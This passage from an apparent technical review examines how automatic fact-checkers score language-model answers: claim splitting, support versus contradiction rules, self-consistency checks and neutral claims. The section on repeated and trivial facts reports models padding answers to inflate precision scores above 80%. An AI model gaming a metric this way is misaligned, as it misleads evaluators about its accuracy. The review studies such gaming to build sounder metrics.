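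Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, adds an explicit step for ambiguity. A language model first removes content that can't be verified. It then looks for sentences with more than one reading. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies made progress in both fields, or that each made progress in one. If the surrounding text shows which one is meant, the model rewrites the sentence to make that clear. If not, Claimify discards the whole sentence, even if parts of it are clear. This prevents the checker from judging a claim that the answer never made, but a discarded sentence also can't lower the score.

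Claimify produces claims, and another system judges them. Its developers tested it with SAFE's verification prompt and recorded only whether the evidence supported each claim. They ran Claimify and three other methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. One of the other methods, DnD, splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt.

| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the answer | Verifiable details captured | Unverifiable details left out |
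|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |

VeriScore's filter removed nearly all the unverifiable material but also almost half of the verifiable details, so any errors in those details went unchecked. About one in nine of DnD's claims did not follow from the answer, so a model could gain or lose points for things it hadn't written. Claimify's developers designed this test and graded the results with GPT-4o, though they reviewed samples by hand and mostly agreed with its grades.

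Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) calculate in *VERIFASTSCORE* that VeriScore takes about 100 seconds to check a typical 14-sentence answer, with 14 calls to extract claims, 23 searches and 23 calls to judge the claims. Their replacement, VeriFastScore, searches once for each sentence and gives all the results to a model with 8 billion parameters. In one pass, the model writes out the claims and labels each one "supported" or "unsupported", with no separate label for contradictions.

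VeriFastScore is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, and the two methods' scores for individual answers have a correlation of 0.80. When GPT-4o was given a few examples of the same task, its scores had a correlation of 0.33 with VeriScore's. VeriFastScore and VeriScore agree less on single claims than the 0.80 correlation might suggest. VeriFastScore gave the same verdict on 66% of the claims VeriScore had extracted, gave a different verdict on 18%, and missed 15%. Rajendhran and colleagues trained VeriFastScore on VeriScore's output, so it probably learned some of VeriScore's mistakes.

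All these automatic scores thus end up with two labels and apply the support rule. We can't recalculate them under the contradiction rule, because the merged label doesn't record which of the failed claims the source contradicts.

### Claims that lose their context

Splitting a sentence can remove words that limited its meaning. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, an answer describes a podcast about electric vehicles on which the host's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. A splitter might reduce this to "John Smith supports government regulations". If Smith has opposed regulation in health care, a search may find that fact, and the claim fails even though the original sentence was right. The contradiction rule would make the same error, since the evidence appears to refute the shortened claim.

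Splitting can also make a false statement count as supported. Suppose an answer states that people have described a man named Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, and the splitter produces "Miller has been described as an architect". A page about a building architect called John Miller would support the fragment even if the statement about immigration were false.

Rewriting a claim so it can stand alone is called *decontextualisation*. It's hard to say in advance how much context is enough. For example, "the court" is vague in most sentences, but in a claim that the court halted the Florida recount and helped secure George W. Bush's presidency, it can only mean the US Supreme Court. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore tested whether missing context changed the verdict. For each claim, they wrote a second version with as much context as possible, searched for evidence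 on each version separately and compared the results.

With Google Search, between 6.5% and 7.4% of claims passed in their original form but failed with the full context, depending on the splitter. Between 4.5% and 5.9% failed in their original form but passed with the full context. Roughly one claim in eight therefore got a different verdict when its context was restored. A further 8% to 10% passed in both versions, but the evidence for the original did not support the fuller one, as with the two Millers. Some of these differences may come from the search, since a longer claim leads to different pages. But all four splitters in the test are designed to restore context, so one that wasn't would probably do worse.

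FActScore makes no such attempt. Song and colleagues found that it produces claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game". This does less harm in biographies than it would elsewhere, because FActScore searches only the person's own page. When Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from their automatic judge, they attributed 7% to missing context and 70% to passages that contained no direct evidence.

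The human annotators saw the original sentence and had to take it into account. If a biography stated that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry while she was at Sorbonne University, they were to mark "Marie Curie was in Sorbonne University" as supported only if she was there when she won. The automatic judge receives the fact without that sentence, so it may accept a fact that a person would reject.

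### How finer splitting changes the score

Splitting has no obvious stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, one for each state. But as Metropolitansky and Larson point out, we could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists".

Suppose a model writes this about the footbridge: "The bridge opened in 1987. It closed for six months in 2019 after a boat hit it." The web page confirms both dates and the length of the closure. It mentions cracks but no boat. A boat might have caused the cracks, so the claim about the collision is neutral. We can split this answer into sentences or into smaller claims.

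| Splitting | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| By sentence | It opened in 1987 | supported |
| By sentence | It closed for six months in 2019 after a boat hit it | neutral |
| Finer | It opened | supported |
| Finer | It opened in 1987 | supported |
| Finer | It closed | supported |
| Finer | It closed in 2019 | supported |
| Finer | It closed for six months | supported |
| Finer | It closed for six months in 2019 | supported |
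| Finer | It closed after a boat hit it | neutral |

Under the support rule, the answer scores 50% (1/2) with the first splitting and 86% (6/7) with the second. FActScore's length penalty would lower these scores to 1% and 56%. The contradiction rule gives 100% both times because nothing on the page rules out the boat. Finer splitting raised the support score here because most of the details around the invented one were correct. If the model had also invented the boat's name, captain and cargo, finer splitting could have lowered the score.

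The overlapping claims in the table resemble those in FActScore's prompt, which SAFE also uses. One of the prompt's examples breaks down a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins. It begins with "Collins became an astronaut" and adds a few words at a time until it reaches "Collins became one of the third group of astronauts selected by NASA in 1963". That makes five facts about one event, and four of them would still pass if the year were wrong.

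Min and colleagues told their annotators that when facts overlapped, they should judge only the information each one added. If a biography said a singer won a Grammy in 2013, when he won an Academy Award that year, the annotators would fail "He won the Grammy Award" but pass "He won the Grammy Award in 2013", because the year is right. An automatic judge that evaluates each fact as a whole should fail both.

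Annotators could also mark a fact as irrelevant if it depended on an earlier mistake. An example sentence in their instructions wrongly names *Always* as the actor Brad Johnson's first film, then adds that Steven Spielberg directed it and that it came out in 1989. Because the first fact is false, the other two don't belong in the biography, even though they are true. The automatic FActScore has no such label. If it accepted both facts about the film, the sentence would score 2/3.

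### Repeated and trivial facts

A model can also raise its precision by repeating an obvious fact in different words. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to do this for the footballer Adil Rami. It replied that he was a professional football player, that he was part of a football squad and that he was a player in a football league. The researchers found that models trained to write like this could easily score above 80%. FActScore's length penalty doesn't prevent this, because each repetition counts as another fact.

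Their remedy, Core, sits between the splitter and the verifier and selects which claims to count. It gives each claim *i* a weight *w*ᵢ and a variable *x*ᵢ, which is 1 if Core keeps the claim and 0 if it doesn't. Core then chooses the values of *x* that make the sum of *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ as large as possible, subject to two conditions:

- It can't keep two claims if one of them entails the other.
- At least a set share of the claims it keeps must follow from the sentences they came from.

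The first condition removes repetition, and the weights reduce the influence of trivial claims. Core starts from a list of statements that are true of almost anyone in the subject area, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". A claim's weight is −log *P*, where *P* is the estimated probability of the claim given those statements. A claim with a probability of 0.95 has a weight of 0.05, while one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 4.6. Core also drops claims that follow from the listed statements.

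Jiang and colleagues then added repetitive or uninformative text to biographies they had deliberately corrupted. The added text could raise the corrupted biographies' ordinary scores above those of clean ones, but this did not happen when they used Core.

Core would keep three or four of the seven claims from the finer splitting of the footbridge answer, depending on whether it keeps "It closed for six months in 2019" or the two separate claims about the year and the length of the closure. The answer would then score 2/3 or 3/4, which is lower than 6/7 but still higher than the 1/2 it gets when we split by sentence. Core therefore reduces the effect of the splitting but doesn't remove it.

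A search for contradictions would not catch this kind of padding. Repeated and trivial facts are consistent with the source and with each other, so an answer made entirely of them would score 100% under the contradiction rule.

### True facts that mislead in combination

A paragraph can be false as a whole even when every claim in it is true. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a biography that mixes up two men called Dick Hanley, one a swimmer and the other known for American football. Wikipedia supports each fact for one man or the other, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100%.

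The paper's alternative, D-FActScore, sorts the facts in a paragraph into groups, finds the person on Wikipedia who best matches each group, and checks the whole group against that person. If the biography presents the two Hanleys as one man, the facts about the Hanley who wasn't matched should now fail. On such texts, D-FActScore was 8% to 16% lower than FActScore.

A contradiction check might find the mistake if the biography gave Hanley two birth dates, or if the page about the matching person ruled out something in the text. But the footballer's page doesn't rule out a swimming career, since one man could have done both, so the swimming career would be neutral against that page and pass the contradiction rule. D-FActScore catches the mistake because it also requires support.

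*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark made by having GPT-4o mini rearrange summaries of television episodes and books to change the overall narrative while keeping the individual claims correct. If the rearrangement worked as intended, a perfect verifier that saw one claim at a time would pass every claim, and the false story would score 100%.

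A contradiction check is more likely to catch an error in the order of events, provided it compares whole passages. Suppose a model writes, "The bridge closed for six months in 2019. Later, an inspector found cracks," but the source page says the cracks were found before the closure. A splitter that drops "later" produces two supported claims, while a checker that compares the full passage with the page can detect the wrong order. If the model leaves out "later" but still mentions the closure first, readers may still get the wrong idea, but the text no longer states an order that the page could contradict.

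FActScore's instructions to human annotators covered misleading statements of this kind. Annotators had to fail the claim that Elizabeth Taylor and Richard Burton divorced unless the biography also mentioned that they later remarried. An automatic judge that receives only the claim and a passage confirming it has no basis for doing the same.

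## Searching an answer for contradictions

A contradiction check needs only one conflicting passage to reject a claim. If a claim gives a figure of 9,000 walkers a day and the checker finds 4,000 on the web page, it can reject the claim without reading further.

When a search misses relevant evidence, a support check can reject true claims and a contradiction check can accept false ones. Suppose a footbridge opened in 1987, but the checker overlooks the sentence that gives the year. A support check would reject the claim "It opened in 1987" for lack of evidence. A contradiction check would accept that claim, but it would also accept "It opened in 1978", because it found nothing to contradict either one.

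A flag for a contradiction is easier to act on than a flag for missing support. An editor checking a summary against an article can put the two flagged sentences side by side and see whether they conflict. A flag for missing support doesn't point to a passage, so the editor may have to read the whole article to confirm that a detail isn't there. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* that even a perfectly accurate detector is unhelpful if it can't quote the inconsistent sentences, because users can't verify its verdicts and may start to doubt them.

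Contradiction checks also don't flag greetings, opinions or common knowledge. A reply might open with "Happy to help!", call the bridge beautiful and add that bridges let people cross rivers. The page doesn't include any of this, but it doesn't contradict it either. The reply about loving American pancakes is a similar case. A support check has to filter out such material first, and filters sometimes discard real claims too. But a contradiction check also misses the invented local engineer, because nothing on the page contradicts that claim.

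### Using the model's own answers as the source

Sometimes there is no source to check an answer against. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) proposes asking the model the same question many times and comparing the first answer with the rest. The model should repeat a fact it has learned each time, but if it is guessing, the details should vary and the later answers will often contradict the first.

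One version of the method, SelfCheckGPT-NLI, uses a DeBERTa model trained on MultiNLI. It takes each of 20 extra answers as the source and each sentence of the original answer as the claim. From the raw scores for entailment (z_e) and contradiction (z_c), it calculates

`exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))`

and averages the result over the 20 samples. A score near 0 means that the samples agree with the sentence, and a score near 1 means that they contradict it.

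The formula leaves out the neutral score. Suppose the original answer states that a local engineer designed the footbridge, and one sample describes the bridge without mentioning a designer. The NLI model gives raw scores of −2 for entailment, −1 for contradiction and 4 for neutral. The exponentials are 0.135, 0.368 and 54.6, so the formula gives 0.368/0.503 = 0.73. If the denominator included all three labels, the probability of contradiction would be 0.368/55.1, which is under 1%. If the entailment and contradiction scores were swapped, the formula would give 0.27, even though the sample would still not mention a designer.

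This score is one minus *E*/(*E* + *C*), the same ratio that led another checker to accept a claim that was 97% neutral. Averaging over 20 samples helps only if some errors raise the score and others lower it. The errors may all raise it, because models trained on MultiNLI can label texts as contradictory when they are merely about different things. A detail that appears in only one answer may therefore get a high score even if no sample conflicts with it. This could be useful, because a detail the model never repeats is more likely to be a guess, but it means SelfCheckGPT-NLI does not apply a pure contradiction rule.

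Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 1,908 sentences from biographies and similar articles written by GPT-3. Of these sentences, 73% contained an error. They ranked the sentences by score and measured how well the ranking put the wrong ones first, on a scale where a random order would get 73.0 and a perfect one 100. SelfCheckGPT-NLI got 92.5. Another version, which asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, got 93.4. The gap was wider when the task was to find the worst sentences in articles that were not wholly invented. There, SelfCheckGPT-NLI got 45.2 and the other version got 53.2, while a random order would get 29.7. The second version applies the support rule, but it also uses a much larger model, so we can't attribute the improvement to the rule.

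The researchers also replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The correlation between whole-article scores and human judgements rose from 0.74 to 0.79 for the NLI version and from 0.78 to 0.86 for the other version. Resampling is therefore usable when no source exists, but a real source works better.

Results on newer models are weaker. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, using five samples per question. The table gives SelfCheckGPT-NLI's AUC for ranking wrong answers above correct ones.

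| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 73.7 | 69.8 | 62.6 | 62.9 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 71.3 | 60.6 | 67.9 | 70.0 |
| Summaries | 64.4 | 70.0 | 59.2 | 58.9 |
| Mathematics | 81.0 | 76.6 | 68.2 | 61.1 |
| Scientific reasoning | 52.6 | 55.8 | 53.0 | 50.5 |

The method did little better than chance, which is 50, on scientific reasoning. On question answering, perplexity detected errors better than the method did for all four models. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. It needs only one answer, but it requires access to those probabilities, which some companies don't provide. The best detectors, which use the model's internal activity, scored between 78 and 82 on question answering.

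The method's main limitation is that resampling measures how consistently a model gives an answer, and a model can be consistently wrong. If a model has wrongly learned that the footbridge opened in 1978, it may give that year in every sample. The samples then entail the claim, and the score falls to nearly 0. Taking more samples can't fix this. The method can also give a true claim a high score, because a model may recall an obscure fact in only a few of its samples.

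### Weighing support against contradiction

HallDetect, the checker described in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, checks an answer against a supplied document for both support and contradiction. A language model copies out up to ten claims from the answer. The program divides the document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives up to 31 overlapping chunks, and runs an NLI model on every pair of chunk and claim. A claim's score is the highest *E* in any chunk minus the highest *C* in any chunk, and the two values usually come from different chunks.

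HallDetect combines the *n* scores with a geometric mean, the *n*th root of their product, and flags the answer if the result is 0.5 or less. A geometric mean gives low-scoring claims more influence than an ordinary average would. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, so the program flags the answer. If any claim scores zero or less, the program sets the mean to zero and flags the answer.

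The paper presents the automatic flag as a penalty for contradicted claims, but it also catches neutral ones. Neutral claims score close to zero, so a small difference between their entailment and contradiction probabilities can make the score negative. In the paper's worked example, a summary of an article about a light-rail extension adds that the new stations will have underground parking, which the article doesn't mention. The claim's highest entailment probability is 0.06 and its highest contradiction probability is 0.21, so it scores −0.15 and the whole summary fails. These probabilities are illustrative, but the formula would treat real ones the same way.

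A long answer can pass even when it contains a neutral claim with a score just above zero. If nine claims score 0.9 and one scores 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.57 and the answer passes. If that one claim scored −0.01, the answer would fail. In an answer with two claims at 0.9 and one at 0.01, the mean would be 0.20, so the answer would fail either way. HallDetect therefore behaves much like a support check on short answers, but on long ones its verdict on a neutral claim can depend on noise. Taking the highest contradiction probability from as many as 31 chunks probably pushes neutral claims towards failure, because one chunk is enough to produce a false contradiction.

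On summaries of news articles, HallDetect found between 96% and 100% of the unfaithful summaries, depending on which language model extracted the claims, but only 58% to 64% of its flags were correct. HallDetect's NLI model, run once on the whole article and summary, found 52% of the unfaithful summaries, and 83% of its flags were correct. On F1, which combines these two measures, HallDetect scored 0.73 to 0.77, the single run scored 0.64, and a detector that compared resampled summaries scored 0.69 to 0.73.

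HallDetect, like all the other methods in the test, did badly on TofuEval, a set of dialogue summaries. At its best F1 there, 0.36, it found 94% of the unfaithful summaries but raised more than three false alarms for every correct flag. The tests used compressed language models from 2024 and did not include MiniCheck, the closest competitor, so they don't show how HallDetect compares with the best current checkers.

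### How reliably models find contradictions

We can also ask a language model whether a text contains a contradiction. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, did this with sets of documents like those a search system might retrieve. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote contradictions into 1,167 of the 1,867 sets. Some were within a single document, some were between two, and others were conditional, meaning that a third document made the first two incompatible. For example, one document states that a family always spends winter holidays in the tropics, another that they ski every winter, and a third that they take only one holiday a year.

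The models missed many contradictions but raised few false alarms. Telling Claude 3 Sonnet to think step by step raised the share of contradictions it found from 30% to 57%, and 95% of those it then reported were real. The same instruction lowered Llama 3.3 70B's share from 54% to 20%. Contradictions between two documents were the easiest, and Llama found 89% of them. No model found more than 46% of those within a single document.

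Two human annotators also missed some contradictions. They saw only sets that were supposed to contain one, and identified 84 of the 100 simpler cases and 17 of the 40 conditional ones. Some of the conditional cases may not have been contradictions. In one published example, the first two documents are identical, so no third document could make them incompatible.

The high share of correct alarms also depends on how common contradictions were in the test. We calculate from the published figures that Claude raised a false alarm on about 5% of the consistent sets. If only one set in 20 had contained a contradiction, about 38% of Claude's alarms would have been correct instead of 95%. This may help explain why detectors do worse on ordinary documents. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) reports a search for contradictions in real privacy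 policies. Between 9.1% and 26.3% of the contradictions that the language model reported were genuine, depending on the set-up. The model still found genuine contradictions that specialised tools had missed.

Tan and colleagues tested whether models can detect a contradiction in a document and quote the sentence responsible. They used 891 documents, about half of which contained one sentence that contradicted the rest. GPT-4o recognised 76% of the inconsistent documents but also flagged 40% of the consistent ones. Asking it to review its own answer cut the false alarms to 14%, but it then recognised only 67% of the inconsistent documents. Although a contradiction is in principle easy to show to a reader, GPT-4o quoted the right sentence only 70% of the time when it correctly reported an inconsistency. Removing the quoted sentences, asking again and then filtering the results raised this to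 76%.

The task is much easier when the model already has a specific claim to check. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare a claim with each document in a set and decide whether some documents supported it while others contradicted it. The model found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. The researchers examined 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to mistakes in the official labels. This test used newer models than the previous two, so some of the improvement may come from the model rather than the task.

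Newer models still miss conflicts while doing other work. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 pairs of conflicting figures in document collections for legal due diligence. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 to write reports on any warning signs, but didn't tell them about the planted figures. Working alone, the models read both figures in 50.2% of cases but flagged only 16.2% of the conflicts.

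The models failed at different stages. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each flagged 16% of the conflicts, but Luna had read both figures in 70% of cases and Haiku in only 21%. Haiku missed most conflicts because it had not read both figures. Dividing the reading among several agents raised the share of pairs read to 68.7%, but the share flagged fell to 13.2%. The reading agents often left one figure out of their reports to the lead agent.

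According to *Beyond Imitation* (2026), AI systems that review scientific papers have similar trouble finding contradictions that GPT-4.1 wrote for insertion into the papers. These should be easier to spot than genuine mistakes because they disrupt the surrounding text.

These results all suggest that a checker should first extract the claims, then compare each one with the source. If it is only asked to look for contradictions, the model must also work out which of many pairs of statements matter. Twenty documents make 190 pairs of documents, and each document contains many statements.

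### When the sources contradict each other

A claim can be both supported and contradicted when its sources disagree. If three web pages date the footbridge's opening to 1987 and a fourth dates it to 1986, a support check that pools the pages will pass the claim "It opened in 1987" because at least one page backs it, while a contradiction check will fail it because one page conflicts with it. The contradiction check can't give a lower score than the support check when the sources are consistent, but here it does.

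Such conflicts are common. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues cite earlier work in which a quarter of questions led to contradictory evidence, even though the questions were unambiguous. Their own metric, ConflictScore, measures how much of an answer is disputed. One version gives the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. For each claim, the other version divides the number of documents that contradict it by the number that either support or contradict it, then averages the results over all claims. The claim about 1987 would count as disputed in the first version and score 1/4 in the second. Lower scores are better in both.

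ConflictScore counts a document as supporting a claim if the document supports any part of the claim, so an answer that reports the disagreement can get a better score. If a model writes "Most sources give 1987, but one gives 1986", each of the four pages supports part of the sentence, and the score falls to 0. In a test on 100 contested questions, between 50% and 56% of the claims made by three language models were in dispute. Prompts that asked for more balance made almost no difference, and one made Qwen3 32B's score worse.

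Another option is to let one contradiction override any amount of support. *EdgeJury* (Kumar, 2026) uses this rule in a system where four small language models answer the same question and another model call combines their answers. A verifier then compares each claim in the combined answer with the four originals. It labels the claim "contradicted" if any of the four contradicts it, even if the other three support it. If none contradicts it and at least three support it, the label is "consistent". All other claims are labelled "uncertain". *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses a similar rule in its reward, where a response with even one contradiction loses the full one-point reward.

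This veto suits cases where a false statement would do serious harm, but it becomes stricter as the number of sources grows. Suppose a verifier wrongly reports a contradiction in 2% of the documents it reads. If these errors are independent, a veto over 20 documents will reject about a third of all true claims, because 1 − 0.98²⁰ is 0.33. A single unreliable web page can also cause a true claim to be rejected. Kumar's system limits the problem by using only four sources, all answers to the same question.

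The veto can't catch errors that all four answers share, as Kumar acknowledges. On a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, the system answered 76.2% of the questions correctly. When every claim was labelled "consistent", which happened on 85.4% of the questions, it was right 88.7% of the time, so about one in nine of these answers was still wrong. These figures imply that it got only about 3% of the remaining questions right, far worse than guessing. That seems implausibly low, so the benefit of the labels needs confirming.

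*CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) weighs the evidence instead. A language model labels each piece of evidence as supporting or refuting the claim and rates its quality from 0 to 1, based on how directly it addresses the claim, how well details such as names and dates match, how reliable the source is and how much factual content it has. The program then adds up the ratings on each side and chooses the side with the higher total. A single weak contradiction therefore cannot outweigh strong support, and even two rumours rated 0.3 each would count for less than one official statement rated 0.9. Ties count as refuted. If the supporting total is higher, the model makes two further checks, and the claim still fails if the evidence turns out to be insufficient.

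CoVer gave the correct verdict on 86.0% of posts from the social network X that had conflicting user notes. But 81.5% of posts in the full dataset are labelled "refuted", so always giving that verdict would have done nearly as well. CoVer's balanced accuracy was only 64.5%. If the test posts had the same mix as the full dataset, it correctly labelled about 99% of the refuted posts but only 30% of the supported ones. One comparison method had a lower accuracy, 82.8%, but a higher balanced accuracy, 76.1%. CoVer weighs support against contradiction, but it treats ties and insufficient evidence as refutation, which makes it close to a strict support rule.

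## Claims on which the source is silent

The two rules disagree only about neutral claims, so the choice between them matters most where such claims are common. Three studies kept the three verdicts separate, so we can calculate both scores for each study.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini generate roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. In a random sample of 1,000 articles, 567 were on subjects that had Wikipedia pages. A smaller OpenAI model took up to ten claims from each of those 567 and checked them against the corresponding Wikipedia page. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 170 answers to questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators checked the claims in these answers against web pages from vetted sites.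 The oldest figures come from the 2024 study behind VeriScore, in which people compared 320 claims with search results.

| Claims checked | Supported (support rule score) | Contradicted | Neutral | Contradiction rule score | Score without neutral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% | 98.8% | 98.3% |
| Answers about Japanese rumours | 53.5% | 14.4% | 32.2% | 85.6% | 78.8% |
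| VeriScore study | 55.0% | 2.8% | 42.2% | 97.2% | 95.1% |

The second row leaves out 175 claims that the annotators could not evaluate, such as opinions. Of all 1,913 claims, including those 175, 48.6% were supported, 13.1% contradicted, 29.2% neutral and 9.1% impossible to evaluate.

The last column shows a third score, *s*/(*s* + *c*), which leaves out the neutral claims. Saeed and Razniewski call this "precision", a word that in this field usually means *s*/*n*. The contradiction score, (*s* + *u*)/(*s* + *c* + *u*), adds the neutral claims to both the top and the bottom of that fraction, which cannot lower the score. The third score is therefore never lower than the support score or higher than the contradiction score.

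Dropping the neutral claims gives almost the same result as the contradiction rule when contradictions are rare. For example, an answer with one supported claim and 99 invented details that no source mentions would score 100% under both methods.

The published figure for the encyclopedia articles is 97.1% instead of 98.3% because Saeed and Razniewski score each article and then average the scores. An article with one supported claim, one contradicted claim and eight neutral ones scores 50% and counts as much as an article with ten supported claims.

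When nearly every claim passes, it is also hard to tell from the score which system is better. Saeed and Razniewski compared GPT-5-mini's articles on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most edited subjects with those in Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. GPT-5-mini scored 86.0% and Grokipedia 79.1% under the support rule, but they would score 99.2% and 98.2% under the contradiction rule.

Saeed and Razniewski also point out that 68.4% is more than 21 points below GPT-5-mini's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They attribute the gap to unverifiable claims, not false ones. But a multiple-choice test has an answer key for every question, so no answer can receive a neutral verdict. Under the contradiction rule, the same articles would score higher than the model did on the test. The gap therefore depends on both the scoring rule and the model's knowledge.

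### Why the shares differ

The share of contradicted claims was 12 times higher for the Japanese answers than for the encyclopedia articles. Niwa and colleagues chose questions about rumours, which models are likely to get wrong and official bodies are likely to have addressed. For example, one answer stated that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money, but a page on the subject stated that it was free. The answers also came from older models, including GPT-3.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

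Claims that journalists choose to check are even more likely to be false. In AVERITEC, the dataset of real fact-checks, 57% to 62% of claims are refuted, depending on the part of the dataset, and only 6% to 9% have too little evidence for a verdict. Schlichtkrull and colleagues attribute the imbalance to journalists' preference for false or misleading claims. The share with too little evidence is probably low because the annotators could follow the links in a finished fact-check. The researchers also discarded any claims on which annotators still disagreed after a second round, which may have included many borderline cases.

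The neutral share also depends on how much the source covers. GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia began with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and the links in each article supplied the next subjects. The neutral share rose from 4% of claims among subjects one link away from Bush to 43% among subjects six links away. The supported share fell from 94% to 56%, while the contradicted share never rose above 2%. All these subjects had Wikipedia pages, but the pages on more obscure subjects were presumably shorter. The score that leaves out neutral claims fell only from 97.9% to 96.5% over the same distance.

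In the VeriScore study, annotators saw short extracts from up to ten search results instead of full pages. Song and colleagues found two common reasons for an inconclusive verdict. Some claims were too general to check, such as one about an unnamed systematic review published in 2019. In other cases, the search results covered parts of a claim but not the connection between them. For example, one claim stated that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, but no result mentioned both stuffed tigers and the era. Only 7 of the 135 inconclusive claims had both supporting and contradicting evidence.

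Annotation rules can change the neutral share too. In the Japanese study, a claim counted as supported if one annotator found support and the other two found nothing, because that one annotator could cite a passage. A majority vote would have made the claim neutral. The annotators had pages to read for all but two claims, usually nine or ten per claim, so their neutral verdicts rarely came from a search that returned no pages.

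Niwa and colleagues also recorded how each claim related to the question. We calculate from their counts that about 30% of the claims that answered the question or added related information were neutral, compared with 54% of the claims with no direct relation to the question.

### When silence counts against a claim

Saeed and Razniewski instructed their judge: "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence." If the evidence didn't mention something, the judge had to call the claim "insufficient", their word for neutral, and never "refuted". They added this because a judge without the instruction tends to treat a missing fact as a contradiction. A program also looked for "refuted" verdicts whose explanations contained phrases such as "does not mention" and changed them to "insufficient". It changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts.

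The instruction is a sensible way to keep the verdicts separate, but as a general principle it is wrong. Silence is evidence against a claim if the source would probably have mentioned the fact had it been true. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true before we look at the source, and *m* the probability that the source would mention it if it were true. If we assume that the source would not mention a false claim at all, the probability that the claim is true after we find nothing is

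`p(1 − m) / (1 − pm)`

Suppose a model claims that the footbridge closed for repairs in 2005, and we initially give this a probability of 50%. If the city keeps a register of bridge closures that is 98% complete, and the register has no entry for the footbridge in 2005, the probability falls to 2%. If the source is instead a short web page that mentions only one closure in ten, and it doesn't mention this one, the probability falls only to 47%.

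Database designers call the first approach the *closed-world assumption*, under which anything missing from the database is false. It works for a bus timetable or a list of a company's directors if the list is complete and up to date. A register last updated in 2004 won't include a closure in 2005. The answers to many ordinary questions can also change over time. Niwa and colleagues found that this was true of 46% of their questions, so they recorded the date they collected the evidence for each claim.

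Summaries are a special case because readers assume that the document contains whatever the summary says. If an article doesn't mention who designed a bridge, a summary that credits a local engineer misreports the article, even if a local engineer did design it. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) applies this standard to answers that a model is supposed to base only on supplied documents. Its verdict "Not Fully Supported" covers claims that the documents contradict, only weakly imply or don't address. This is the support rule, and it suits the paper's examples of a lawyer summarising earlier cases and a customer service agent answering from a company's policies.

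The opposite case is an answer about the world in general, checked against whatever pages a search returns. No collection of pages is complete, and the less well known the subject, the less likely any page is to mention a true detail. A neutral verdict is therefore weak evidence that a claim is false.

Claims that something did not happen are hard for both kinds of checker to assess, since few sources list non-events. One answer in the Japanese study stated that nobody had announced a decision to abolish a gift tax exemption in 2024. The annotators marked this as supported because they found a page saying the existing system would stay in place. Without that page, the absence of any announcement from the tax authorities would still have been good evidence for the claim, but a checker that ignores silence would have labeled it neutral.

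Invented claims cause the reverse problem, because nobody publishes a denial until the claim has spread. Schlichtkrull and colleagues cite earlier work on the claim that COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks. A direct search finds nothing to refute it. To find evidence against it, a checker has to know the reasoning behind it, that vaccine production requires a chemical extracted from sharks.

Verdicts are also least reliable where a judge must tell silence from contradiction. A human expert reviewed 99 of the LLMpedia judge's verdicts on Wikipedia evidence, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 31 neutral, 29 supported and 27 contradicted verdicts. But neutral verdicts were 25 times as common as contradicted ones in the full sample, so even a low error rate among them could mean many missed contradictions. If both rejected neutral verdicts were missed contradictions, and the same rates held throughout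 the full sample, the true contradicted share would be about 2.8% instead of 1.2%. Two verdicts are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how uncertain the 1.2% figure is.

### What a poor search does to the scores

When a search misses the relevant page, the support rule fails true claims and the contradiction rule passes false ones. Such misses can be common. Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined 20 claims from AVERITEC and found that their 2023 search system had returned useful evidence for only 9 of them. Searching with the questions written by human annotators would have raised that number to 16.

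To see the effect on the scores, suppose an answer contains 80 true claims and 20 false ones. Suppose also that evidence exists for or against every claim, that the search is equally likely to find it for each claim, and that the verifier makes no mistakes.

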